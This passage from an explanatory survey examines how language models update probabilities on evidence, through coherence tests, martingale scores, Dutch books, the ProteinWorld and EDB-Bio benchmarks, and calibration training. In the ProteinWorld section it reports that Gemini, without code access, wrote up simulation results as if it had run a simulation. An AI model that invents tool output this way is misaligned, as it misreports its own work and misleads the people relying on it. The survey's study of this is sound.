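| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70.4% and 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 73.8% and 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74.3% and 75.8% |

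Larger models were more coherent. Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of parameter count. It also rose with scores on four of six benchmarks, including GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions) and the hardest problems in a mathematics collection. The correlations with the other two were positive but not statistically significant. About a quarter of the time, even the most coherent model in the table updated in the opposite direction to the one its own likelihoods implied.

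All of these models are small by current standards, and Imran and colleagues advise caution in extending the trend to larger models or those with further training.

### What the correlation leaves out

Suppose a model's own likelihoods imply log-odds updates of 1, 2 and −1, but its log-odds actually change by 0.1, 0.2 and −0.1. The correlation between the two series is 1, but the model's responsiveness is only 0.1. In the website case, such a model would go from 0.20 to about 0.24 on evidence that its own likelihoods imply should take it to 0.67. Adding a constant to every change doesn't affect the correlation either. Changes of 1.1, 1.2 and 0.9 would also give a correlation of 1, even though the last change means the model became more confident after seeing contrary evidence.

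The slopes in the table range from 0.29 to 0.49, so all ten models updated less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied. The larger GPT-2 model has a higher coefficient but a lower slope than the smaller one, so the two measures don't always rise together.

Imran and colleagues could not say why every model underreacted, but they found that the slope was lower for less probable evidence. Noor and Yang predict this pattern for a mistrustful reader, who discounts rare signals more heavily. Measurement noise could also explain it. The probability of a long, unusual sentence depends on many details of wording, so the measured likelihoods of improbable evidence may be noisier. Noise in the expected updates flattens a fitted line even if the model is perfectly coherent.

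The average squared difference between expected and observed updates would penalise small movements, but a model that assigns every word the same probability would get a perfect score. Its expected and observed updates are both zero, even though its probabilities carry no information. Imran and colleagues rejected the measure for this reason. They suggest that the same flaw may also explain why *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) found GPT-4 no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5.

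More recent results are mixed. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models came close to Bayesian updating by default, but deviated from it in predictable ways even when the researchers told them to follow Bayes' rule. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the coefficient to long interactions. In the early rounds, the models' internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than their stated beliefs did, but the models' updating got worse as the interaction went on. A short test may therefore overstate how coherently a model will update over a long task.

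### The information processing gap

In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) treat a language model as an information processing rule, which takes in a prior and some evidence and outputs a new belief. They define the information processing gap as how far that belief deviates from the Bayesian update.

A common way to measure the distance between two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between them. Take the model that should have answered 0.50 by its own estimates but answered 0.30. The distance is:

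0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.5) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.5) ≈ 0.12 bits

If the model had stayed at 0.20, the distance would have been 0.28 bits. This kind of distance therefore detects a failure to update, which a correlation can miss. But it does not show the direction of the error, because an answer of 0.70 is also 0.12 bits from 0.50.

Chen and colleagues tried several ways of having models take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others appeared to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristic updates often led to better task performance than exact Bayesian calculation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is wrong, or misspecified.

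In the website case, for example, the model that overrated a restart's effect on a bad disk raised its probability that the update was at fault from 0.20 to 0.30. That followed exactly from its own probabilities, but the correct answer was 0.67. A second model has the same mistaken belief about disks, but it has read many incident reports in which removing an update fixed the problem and the engineers blamed the update. It jumps to 0.60, which is incoherent with its own probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the update was at fault, 0 if it wasn't), so lower is better. The coherent model averages 0.36 and the incoherent one averages 0.23, close to the 0.22 that the correct answer would earn.

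Mistaken assumptions can also make exact updating go too far. A model that counted the monitor's alert and its email as separate pieces of evidence would arrive at 0.94, and updating less would bring it closer to the correct 0.67.

The finding has a second possible explanation. The exact calculation uses likelihoods elicited from the model, and these may poorly reflect the model's information about disks. If so, the calculation would do badly even if that information were sound. Either way, an update that fails a coherence test may still be the best answer the model can give.

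### The martingale condition

Another test doesn't require likelihoods. It relies on the fact that a Bayesian reasoner's belief today equals the expected value of their belief tomorrow. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

Before the engineer removes the update, her belief that it caused the outage is 0.20. The site will come back with probability 0.20 × 0.8 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.24, and her belief will then rise to 0.667. With probability 0.76 it will stay down, and her belief will fall to 0.053. The average of the two, weighted by how probable they are, is:

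0.24 × 0.667 + 0.76 × 0.053 = 0.20

The reasoner's belief is certain to change, but she cannot predict which way it will move on average. If she could, she would already have a reason to change it, and a bettor could exploit the discrepancy with a set of bets called a Dutch book.

Suppose she accepts good news for her hypothesis and ignores bad news, so that her belief rises to 0.667 if the site comes back and stays at 0.20 if it doesn't. The expected value of her belief is then 0.31, and the excess over 0.20 reveals the bias. The condition is much less sensitive to underreaction in both directions. With a responsiveness of 0.26, her belief would go to 0.30 or to 0.145, and the expected value would be 0.18. If she never updated, it would be exactly 0.20, so a model that ignores all evidence satisfies the condition.

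Falck, Wang and Holmes tested whether language models meet the condition in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024). The models violated it on artificial tasks such as predicting random draws from a simple distribution, and the paper concluded that language models cannot be regarded as Bayesian in general. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) accepts the violation but argues that the same type of model can still be optimal by information-theoretic standards and have well-calibrated uncertainty.

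### Movement when nothing new arrives

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used multiple-choice questions because they considered the artificial tasks too remote from ordinary use. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same common-sense question repeatedly, one answer per line, and measured the probability of each option before every new answer. The model's own guesses carry no information about the question, so the probabilities should stay the same on average.

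The models' probabilities drifted noticeably over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Kim, Lee and colleagues compare this to the warm-up period of a statistical simulation. They tentatively suggest that the list of earlier answers gives the model a summary of its own uncertainty. The drift largely disappeared when they first collected five answers separately and put them in the prompt. They also reduced the drift, without losing accuracy, by penalizing it during training.

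The researchers note that stable averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale condition. If a tester measures the prior during the initial drift and the posterior after it, some of the difference between them will come from the drift rather than the evidence.

Longer reasoning can also shift a belief without new evidence. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had six models write out their reasoning on three types of question: forecasts of real events, opinions from an internet forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each stage between 0 and 1. The researchers then fitted a line:

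change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant

The slope M is the Martingale Score, and the condition requires it to be zero. A positive score means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. With a score of 0.10, a claim that starts at a probability of 0.80 gains 0.05 more per step of reasoning, on average, than one that starts at 0.30.

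The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, question type and prompt. It averaged 0.103 for the forum opinions, 0.086 for the conference papers and 0.037 for the forecasts. Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the overall average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with no instruction. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

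A model can get a positive score without being stubborn. If its first estimates lean the right way but are too close to the middle, good reasoning will push them outwards and produce the same slope. This explanation fits the forecasting questions poorly, because higher scores went with worse Brier scores, and at a score of about 0.04 the forecasts were worse than answering 0.50 every time. He et al. acknowledge that they could not show the same link for the conference papers, and the forum opinions have no correct answers to check.

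Their study also concerns how a model reacts to its own reasoning, and leaves its reaction to new external evidence for later work. The bias may be reversed for external evidence. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) finds overreaction to new data, measured in part with the same score.

### Evidence of different quality

Bayes' rule also makes predictions that one can check without arithmetic. Supporting evidence should raise confidence, contrary evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested these predictions on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. They took questions with a supporting passage and altered the passage in various ways. In the conflicting version, every sentence contradicts the original. The contradictory version keeps the original and adds some negated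 sentences. The coincidental version reaches the right answer through a guess or a vague memory. The table shows the results for science questions.

| Passage supplied | GPT-3.5 Turbo: stated confidence | GPT-3.5 Turbo: accuracy | GPT-4o: stated confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.670 | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| Original | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| About half of the original | 0.928 | 0.770 | 0.948 | 0.820 |
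| Contradictory | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.977 | 0.905 |
| Coincidental | 0.835 | 0.854 | 0.902 | 0.880 |
| Conflicting | 0.827 | 0.572 | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| Irrelevant | 0.714 | 0.530 | 0.861 | 0.700 |

Supporting passages raised confidence, as they should, but irrelevant passages lowered it more than openly conflicting ones did. Passages from a very different field did less harm than passages on another question from the same dataset, so the models seem to have struggled most with text that looked as if it might be relevant.

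The conflicting passages are harder to interpret, because the stated confidence refers to whatever answer the model gives. Suppose a model is 0.85 confident in the right answer, reads a false passage and becomes 0.83 confident in the wrong one. Its stated confidence has barely changed, but its belief in the original answer has fallen sharply. On mathematical word problems, conflicting passages raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 8 to 2 per cent. The model may well have followed the false reasoning, which would make it too responsive. A test of updating should therefore track the probability of one fixed answer.

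Kim, Kim and Thorne also varied the strength of the evidence. Both passages in a pair contained the right answer, but one might cite a reputable source instead of an anonymous post, or a controlled experiment instead of a casual witness. Stronger evidence raised both the confidence the models stated as a number and the rate at which several sampled answers agreed. Token probabilities did not rise in the same way, so the conclusion about whether the models responded to the quality of the evidence depends on which measure is used.

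### Stated beliefs and choices

A stated probability may also leave out something that the model uses when it acts. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a way to test for this without assumptions about the model's preferences. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a condition in one conversation and, in another, whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

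If a model's stated probability of illness reflects all its information about a patient, also knowing its decision should not help predict any better whether the patient is ill. Among patients assigned a probability of 0.30, the model may diagnose some and clear others, perhaps at random. But if those it diagnoses are ill more often than those it clears, its decisions reflect information missing from the stated probability.

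Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four conditions: heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the test. Llama's stated probabilities left out the most information. Knowing its decision as well as its stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 15 per cent, compared with 5 or 6 per cent for the others. Decisions generally moved in the right direction as stated probabilities rose, with one clear exception, Llama on fever.

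These results differ from those of Igoe and colleagues, whose model stated good probabilities but did not use them well when it chose experiments. Here the choices contained information that the stated probabilities lacked. If a model gives a probability of 0.20 both before and after a diagnostic result, a tester who reads only that number may miss an update that would show in the model's next decision.

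The same study tests a version of the martingale condition. The researchers asked the models for a patient's risk with one detail left out, then for the risk under each possible value of that detail and the probability of each value. The average of the separate risks, weighted by those probabilities, should equal the original figure. The models' errors were usually much larger than those of a statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities. Models whose decisions matched their stated beliefs did not necessarily meet this condition.

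If a model passed the decision tests, its behaviour would be indistinguishable from that of a roughly rational agent that holds the belief the model states. This would not prove that the model holds that belief, and Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass too.

### What a coherent model can still miss

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to recovery after a restart, whether the fault lies in the disk or the software update. Its own likelihood ratio for the site's return is then 1. After reading that the site came back, it leaves the probability that the software update was at fault at 0.20 and replaces the disk. The expected and observed belief updates are both zero, so the information processing gap is zero, and the decision matches the stated belief. But the site's return actually favoured the software update as the cause by a factor of 8,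 and the model did not treat it as evidence.

This also limits the value of training a model to be coherent. The model that gave likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2 and then answered 0.30 could become coherent by answering 0.50, or by keeping its answer and raising its estimate of recovery with a bad disk from 0.2 to 0.47. Both changes would remove the inconsistency, but the second would move its likelihood ratio further from the true value of 8. A tester can't determine which change is the improvement from the model's own probabilities, because that depends on how often machines with bad disks actually recover.

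## Testing updates against known posteriors and real outcomes

A record of how often machines with bad disks recover would show whether the model should change its answer or its likelihoods. A tester can get this kind of external standard by generating the evidence from a process with known probabilities, finding out which hypotheses are true, or comparing the model with human forecasters.

### Evidence from a known process

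Coins are the simplest case. A tester picks a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, flips it ten times and gets seven heads. The correct probability of heads on the next flip is (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 0.67. If the coin came from a bag of mostly fair coins, the starting belief might be equivalent to having seen 20 earlier flips, half of them heads. The correct answer would then be 17/30, or 0.57.

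A model that answers 0.57 in the first case may have underreacted to the flips, or it may have assumed that most coins are fair. More flips make that assumption matter less. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the correct answers under the two starting beliefs are 0.70 and 0.67. A long sequence can therefore show whether a model learns from flips, but it reveals little about the model's starting belief. This matters when interpreting *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025), in which Gupta, Corona and colleagues tested models on biased coins.

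### Dutch books

Comparing a model's answers with a correct posterior only makes sense if the answers form a probability distribution. *From Prompts to Posteriors* therefore begins by looking for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. Someone who gives the two candidates in an election probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first wins, and 50 cents for the same kind of ticket on the second. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and pay $1 whoever wins. A Dutch book exists exactly when a set of stated probabilities breaks the basic rules of probability.

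The researchers built 30 scenarios from questions about future events, ten for each of three rules:

- The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1.
- A harder condition cannot be more probable than an easier one.
- Two wordings of the same event must get the same probability.

In separate conversations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a probability of 0.35 that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date, and 0.88 that it would not. It gave a probability of 0.60 that Russia would hold at least 70 per cent of the Donbas, and 0.80 that it would hold at least 75 per cent. For almost every combination of model and rule, more than half the scenarios produced a Dutch book. When the questions came in a single conversation, that share fell to 10 per cent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model.

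The high rates overstate the problem somewhat. The test counts any discrepancy, so giving an event 0.50 and its negation 0.55 is a failure, just as giving them 0.35 and 0.88 is. The models' answers were also randomly sampled, so the same question asked twice might have received different answers. Two supposedly equivalent questions ask whether courts will "block" and whether they will "strike down" restrictions on postal voting, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. The low rates are not conclusive either, because the models could see their earlier answers.

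### Twenty Questions

The same study then tested updating in two settings. One was 20 Questions, in which a model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. The model keeps a changing list of candidates and judges how well each one fits all the answers so far. The researchers scaled these judgements to add up to 1 and treated the result as the model's posterior.

There is no standard figure for the probability that a sea otter "lives mainly on land", so the researchers told the model that the hidden animal was a sea otter and measured the probability it gave each answer. They did this for every candidate and question, and multiplied the results to get the reference posterior. Because this posterior comes from the model's own likelihoods, 20 Questions is a coherence test, even though the correct answer is a real animal.

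### ProteinWorld

In each world of ProteinWorld, the external test, the model has to identify which of eight invented proteins it is dealing with. The prompt gives each protein's prior probability and the distribution of its eight attributes, and describes six possible experiments. The names and numbers are new, so a model cannot have memorized the answers. The researchers generated five worlds and made each protein the correct answer once, for a total of 40 runs.

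In the simple version, an experiment reveals one attribute exactly. In one small example with four equally probable proteins, the measured value is −1.47. Xylocorein's values for this attribute follow a bell curve with mean −0.78 and variance 0.43, while Nebulase's have mean 0.94 and variance 0.81. The other two proteins almost never produce such a value. To find the correct posterior, a model has to:

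1. Calculate the height of each protein's curve at −1.47, which is 0.354 for Xylocorein and 0.0122 for Nebulase.
2. Multiply each height by the protein's prior, here 0.25 for all of them.
3. Divide by the total, which gives 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase.

The likelihood ratio between the two is 29, or 14.6 decibans. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357. It favored the right protein, but its odds moved by only 2.6 decibans, a responsiveness of less than 0.2. With reasoning, it gave the correct probabilities to three decimal places.

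The researchers measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but they weighted it by the correct posterior instead of the model's. For Gemma's answer without reasoning, this gives:

0.967 × log₂(0.967/0.643) + 0.033 × log₂(0.033/0.357) ≈ 0.46 bits

This version severely penalizes ruling out a hypothesis that is still possible. If the correct probability of a protein is 0.26 and the model gives it zero, that protein alone adds 4.7 bits, even after the researchers replace the zero with one in a million to keep the result finite. Giving 0.26 to a protein that the evidence has excluded adds about 0.4 bits. The asymmetry suits a sequence of experiments, because someone who multiplies their last posterior by each new likelihood can never raise a hypothesis's probability from zero.

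### Results with reasoning and code

Five open-weight models took both tests without reasoning: Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Qwen 3.6 35B and two versions of Gemma 4. All five models' probabilities diverged substantially from the correct posterior after a few experiments, including in the simple version of ProteinWorld. The stronger models often picked the most likely protein but gave it too much or too little probability, while the weaker ones did no better than guessing.

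To measure the practical effect, the researchers compared the models with an exact Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. By the end, the models without reasoning gave the true answer at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than the program did. Part of this gap comes from the choice of experiments, because a model with a poor posterior also chooses less informative ones.

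Reasoning closed most of the gap for the three newer models. In simple ProteinWorld, their divergence was close to zero however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout. The remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes or answers cut off when the model ran out of tokens. In 20 Questions, Gemma stayed mostly consistent with its own likelihoods for up to ten questions. That comparison is less controlled because the readout also changed, from token probabilities without reasoning to written probabilities with reasoning. ProteinWorld used written probabilities in both conditions.

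The hard version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the posterior, because attributes depend on one another in non-linear ways and each experiment gives a noisy result that depends on several of them. The usual approach is to simulate many random examples of each protein and average the probability of the observed result across them. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers after two experiments in a small example with four proteins, all equally probable beforehand.

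| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

With reasoning alone, Gemini recognized that it needed a simulation, then reported results as if it had run one. The evidence favours Somatoplexin over Glycorectin by less than 1 deciban, but Gemini's odds between them moved by 20 decibans. When told not to simulate, it reasoned from the average attributes of each protein and ignored most of the variation around them, so it ruled out two possibilities that were still plausible. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation of a million samples per protein, and across the full set of runs its results matched the exact program's.

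Not every model invents the output of a simulation. Gemma 4 31B recognized that it could not run code and went straight to a rough approximation.

In these examples, Gemma without reasoning updated far too little on a strong result, while Gemini without code updated far too much on two weak ones. The prompt contained everything needed to calculate how diagnostic the evidence was, so neither model had to judge that for itself.

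### Real biological hypotheses

In practice, people seldom get a table of likelihoods with their evidence. Igoe and colleagues tested models on published biological results in a benchmark called EDB-Bio. It contains 96,000 hypotheses for training and another 6,000 for testing, divided equally among three fields:

- whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells
- whether a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to grow
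- whether a genetic variant affects a human trait in a stated direction

For each hypothesis, the researchers hid the result of the experiment that tested it directly. The model received up to 16 other results and gave the probability that the hidden result supported the hypothesis. About 40 per cent of the results in the drug data were unrelated controls.

One question is whether the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a gene called LINC00342 in a stomach cancer cell line. The drug lowered the gene's activity in a lung cell line and raised it by a similar amount in a skin cell line, and both changes were statistically significant. The prompt gives the size and margin of error of each change, but not how well lung or skin cells predict stomach cells, so the model has to estimate that from its knowledge of biology. The stomach cell result, which the model isn't shown, supported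 the hypothesis that the drug raises the gene's activity.

A single outcome cannot show whether a probability was right. An engineer who assigns a probability of 0.67 to the update being the cause and then finds a bad disk may not have made a mistake. An outcome test therefore measures the average error over many cases, and it doesn't require knowing the correct posterior for any of them.

### Good ranking with poor probabilities

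Half the hypotheses in EDB-Bio are supported, and a forecaster who always answers 0.50 gets a Brier score of 0.25. Igoe and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning set to high, and the open-weight Qwen3 30B with and without reasoning. They also trained three versions of Qwen3, called Ibis0. The table's second column shows how often a model gave a supported hypothesis a higher probability than an unsupported one. The third shows the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and the actual frequency of support.

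| Model | Brier score | Correct ranking | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.50 | 0.250 | 50% | 0 |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 66% | 0.310 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 70% | 0.270 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 74% | 0.260 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% | 0.239 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 77% | 0.032 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 73% | 0.033 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 82% | 0.066 |

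The untrained models could tell better hypotheses from worse ones, but their probabilities were generally too low. One reason may be that the researchers selected targets so that half were supported, well above the natural rate. Only about 9 per cent of measurements in the drug data are significant, and in the second field the cells need the gene in about 10 per cent of gene and cell-line pairs. A model that started from a realistic base rate would have given probabilities that were too low for this test.

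The scores by field fit the base-rate explanation. Opus 5 scored 0.202 on the genetics catalogue, which consists mostly of positive findings, and 0.338 on the drug data. The genetics score was better than always answering 0.50. But telling models to start from 0.50 improved their calibration only modestly and made their ranking worse, so the base rate is probably not the whole explanation.

A simple correction fitted to past outcomes helped much more. For each field, the researchers multiplied a model's log-odds by one constant and added another. This barely affects the ranking, but it improved the Brier score from 0.277 to 0.200 for Opus 5 and from 0.288 to 0.206 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the original shortfall therefore came from the scale of the probabilities. The correction requires known outcomes from the same field, so it would not help with a new type of experiment.

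### Measuring the size of each update

A poor Brier score may come from a bad prior, so Igoe and colleagues also measured individual updates. For 256 test hypotheses in each field, they asked the model for a probability with no results, then with one, and so on up to 16. The change in log-odds between two consecutive answers, in decibans, is the weight the model gave to the new result.

On average, every model's belief rose after supporting results, fell after refuting ones, and changed little after inconclusive ones. The catalogue has no refuting results in genetics, so that case could not be tested. The updates were therefore broadly in the right direction, but this comparison does not show whether they were the right size.

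The researchers answered this question with a slope called beta. They grouped updates by size and by the model's prior belief. Among updates from similar prior beliefs, they compared the odds that the hypothesis was supported after an update of a given size with the odds after almost no update. Beta shows how much these odds changed per deciban of update.

For example, a model might often raise a hypothesis's probability from 0.50 to 0.80, a rise of 6.02 decibans. Of the hypotheses it leaves at about 0.50, half are supported, which is odds of 1. Of those it raises to 0.80, 60 per cent are supported, which is odds of 1.5. The outcomes justified a rise of only 1.76 decibans, so beta is 1.76 / 6.02, or 0.29. The model should have answered 0.60.

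A beta below 1 therefore means overreaction, and a beta above 1 means underreaction. Responsiveness and the slopes that Imran and colleagues measured have the opposite meaning, with values below 1 indicating underreaction. For example, a beta of 0.29 corresponds to a responsiveness of about 3.4.

All seven models had a beta below 1. Untrained Qwen3 without reasoning had a beta of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. The Ibis0 classifier had a beta of 0.41. Ibis0 without reasoning reached 0.89 and was the only model whose margin of error included 1. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were between 0.13 and 0.89.

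### Two limits of beta

Random variation in a model's answers pushes beta towards zero. If a model answers 0.50 once and 0.60 the next time for no reason, the test records an update unrelated to the outcome. This makes overreaction look worse than it is. The Ibis0 classifier always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so random variation cannot explain its beta of 0.41. How much random variation affected the results for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is unknown.

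The calculation of beta also excludes results that left a model's answer unchanged. These made up 1 per cent of updates for the classifier but 68 per cent for Ibis0 without reasoning, so the 0.89 describes only the other 32 per cent of Ibis0's cases. Many of the unchanged answers may have been correct, since 88 per cent of the results in the drug data are inconclusive. In other cases, rounding may have hidden a small update, or the model may have ignored a diagnostic result. A model that ignored half of all important results but updated correctly on the rest could still have a beta of 1.

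### How Opus 5 moved least and still overreacted

Igoe and colleagues also added up each model's updates over all 16 results, counting movement towards the truth as positive and movement away from it as negative. Untrained Qwen3 without reasoning moved furthest towards the truth, by an average of 4.37 decibans, and the Ibis0 classifier moved by 3.65. Opus 5 moved least, by 1.39, which would take a starting belief of 0.50 to only 0.58.

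This looks like underreaction, yet Opus 5 also had a beta below 1. The two findings are compatible because the total is a net figure, in which steps in the wrong direction cancel steps in the right one. The model in the example above moves 6 decibans at a time and is right 60 per cent of the time. If it does the same when it lowers its belief, its average movement towards the truth is:

0.6 × 6 − 0.4 × 6 = 1.2 decibans

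Its net progress is even smaller than Opus 5's, although each update is more than three times too large. Larger updates would increase the net figure but make the probabilities less accurate. Untrained Qwen3 had the largest total and the worst Brier score.

A low total can therefore mean that a model reacts too little, or that it often reacts to the wrong things. The second explanation fits Opus 5 better. In the drug data, it gave more weight to a summary of a drug's effects across all genes than to measurements of the gene in question. In the second field, which genes cancer cells need, seeing the results did not clearly improve the accuracy of either Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

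### Training on outcomes

Igoe and colleagues trained Ibis0 with strictly proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best expected score only when they state the probability they believe. One such rule, the Brier score, uses a squared penalty. Someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.67 expects a penalty of 0.22 for saying 0.67 and 0.33 for exaggerating to 1. The two versions of Ibis0 that write out a probability received a reward of 1 minus the Brier penalty. The classifier produces a number directly instead of text, and its training used a logarithmic rule, which is also strictly proper.

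This training needs only the outcomes, unlike Bayesian teaching, in which a model learns to imitate an exact Bayesian calculation. It cut the calibration gap from 0.310 to 0.032 for the version without reasoning, and raised beta from 0.13 to 0.89. After training, reasoning did not further improve the probabilities.

The classifier had the best Brier score and ranking, but its individual updates were more than twice as large as they should have been, so good forecasts overall do not guarantee good updates. In genetics, for instance, the classifier gave the true answer an average probability of 0.73 before it saw any evidence, and seeing 16 results raised that average by only 0.05.

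Some of the gain may come from leaks between the training and test sets. In genetics, 53 per cent of the hidden test results had appeared during training as evidence for another hypothesis. When the researchers removed all such cases, the trained models' average Brier scores changed by no more than 0.005, so the effect seems small.

The benefits of training only partly carried over to a new field. When the researchers trained classifiers on two fields and tested them on the third, the classifiers kept between 58 and 86 per cent of the improvement in calibration, but almost none of the improvement in telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. They had apparently learned how large their probabilities should be, but not which results matter in an unfamiliar field. Even the improvement in calibration may be partly specific to the benchmark, since all three fields have the same artificial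 base rate of 50 per cent.

### Order and combination

If answers behave like beliefs, the order of the evidence should make no difference. Igoe and colleagues tested this by putting one strong supporting result in first, fourth, seventh or tenth place among otherwise neutral evidence. They also paired a supporting result with an artificial one that counted equally strongly against the hypothesis. The effect of the pair should equal the sum of the two separate effects.

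| Model | Extra effect of coming first (decibans) | Error in combining the pair (decibans) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | −0.27 | 0.98 |
| Ibis0, classifier | +1.01 | 4.16 |

The order effects are small. For scale, an extra deciban of evidence would raise a belief from 0.50 to 0.56. In both Qwen3 and Ibis0, reasoning shifted the effect by about half a deciban towards later evidence, although the figure for Qwen3 is very uncertain.

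Errors in combining evidence were larger. Training greatly reduced them in the versions that write a probability, but much less in the classifier, even though the classifier made the best forecasts. GPT-5.6 Sol combined the pair almost perfectly without any training on this benchmark, so its poor Brier score is unlikely to come from combining evidence badly. Its prior and its judgement of how strongly each result should count are more likely causes.

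### Human forecasters as a standard

For questions about elections or wars, there is no known process from which to calculate the correct update, and the outcome arrives only once, perhaps months after the news that should have changed the forecast. Until then, researchers can compare each of a model's revisions with those of human forecasters. *EvolveCast*, a benchmark that makes this comparison, found that models updated their forecasts inconsistently or too little.

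Human forecasters are an imperfect standard because people generally infer too little from new information. In the website case, forecasters with a responsiveness of 0.5 would move from 0.20 to 0.41, although the correct posterior is 0.67. Measured against them, a model that also moved to 0.41 would appear perfect, and one that moved to 0.67 would appear to overreact by a factor of two. If models update even less than people do, they underreact more than the comparison suggests.

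The comparison also assumes that the forecasters and the model learned the same thing at the same time. A forecaster may have read about an event days before the publication of the article that the tester gives the model, so the article should change the forecaster's estimate only a little and the model's a lot. A crowd's average forecast can also lag behind the news because some members have not looked at the question again.

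Despite these problems, human forecasts can still show whether a model updates in the right direction and which news it misses. Before using them as a standard for the size of an update, a tester should check those forecasts against outcomes. The method behind beta would work for this, since it requires only a series of probabilities and the eventual answers.

EDB-Bio includes a different kind of human standard, biologists' rankings of types of evidence by relevance. For example, they ranked a result for the same drug in other cells above one for a different drug with the same mechanism. Of the trained models, Ibis0 without reasoning followed these rankings most closely, but the correlations between relevance and the size of its updates were only 0.18 to 0.37. Where the models disagreed with the experts, they often did so in the same way. In genetics, all of them gave more weight to other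 effects of the same variant than the experts' ranking supported. Igoe and colleagues accept that the models, the ranking or both could be wrong.

### What each test leaves to the model

The results conflict less once we consider how much information each prompt contained. A ProteinWorld version of the website case would state both likelihoods, so the model would only have to calculate, which current models with reasoning and code do very well. The near-perfect results in Shao and colleagues' test likewise depended on a prompt that stated the error rates.

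An EDB-Bio version would include only the fact that the engineer removed the update and the site came back, so the model would have to estimate both probabilities from its knowledge of computers. Reasoning helps less with this, because careful arithmetic cannot correct a bad estimate. Even with reasoning set to high, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on EDB-Bio than always answering 0.50 would have.

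The same model can underreact on one test and overreact on another. Suppose a result has a true likelihood ratio of 2, or about 3 decibans, but the model believes the ratio is 30, or about 15 decibans. If its belief then moves by 6 decibans, a coherence test divides that by the model's own estimate and gives a responsiveness of 0.4, while a test against outcomes divides it by the true value and gives 2. The model overrated the evidence and then updated less than its own estimate implied, so a single label such as "conservative" would hide one of the two errors.

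Neither ProteinWorld nor EDB-Bio tested whether a model would give up a conclusion it had already stated and acted on. An engineer who had blamed the disk and ordered a replacement before the site came back would have to do this. In both tests, the model gave each new probability from a prompt that contained all the evidence so far but not its previous answer. The testers then calculated the update by comparing the two answers.

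## How much new evidence a belief can withstand

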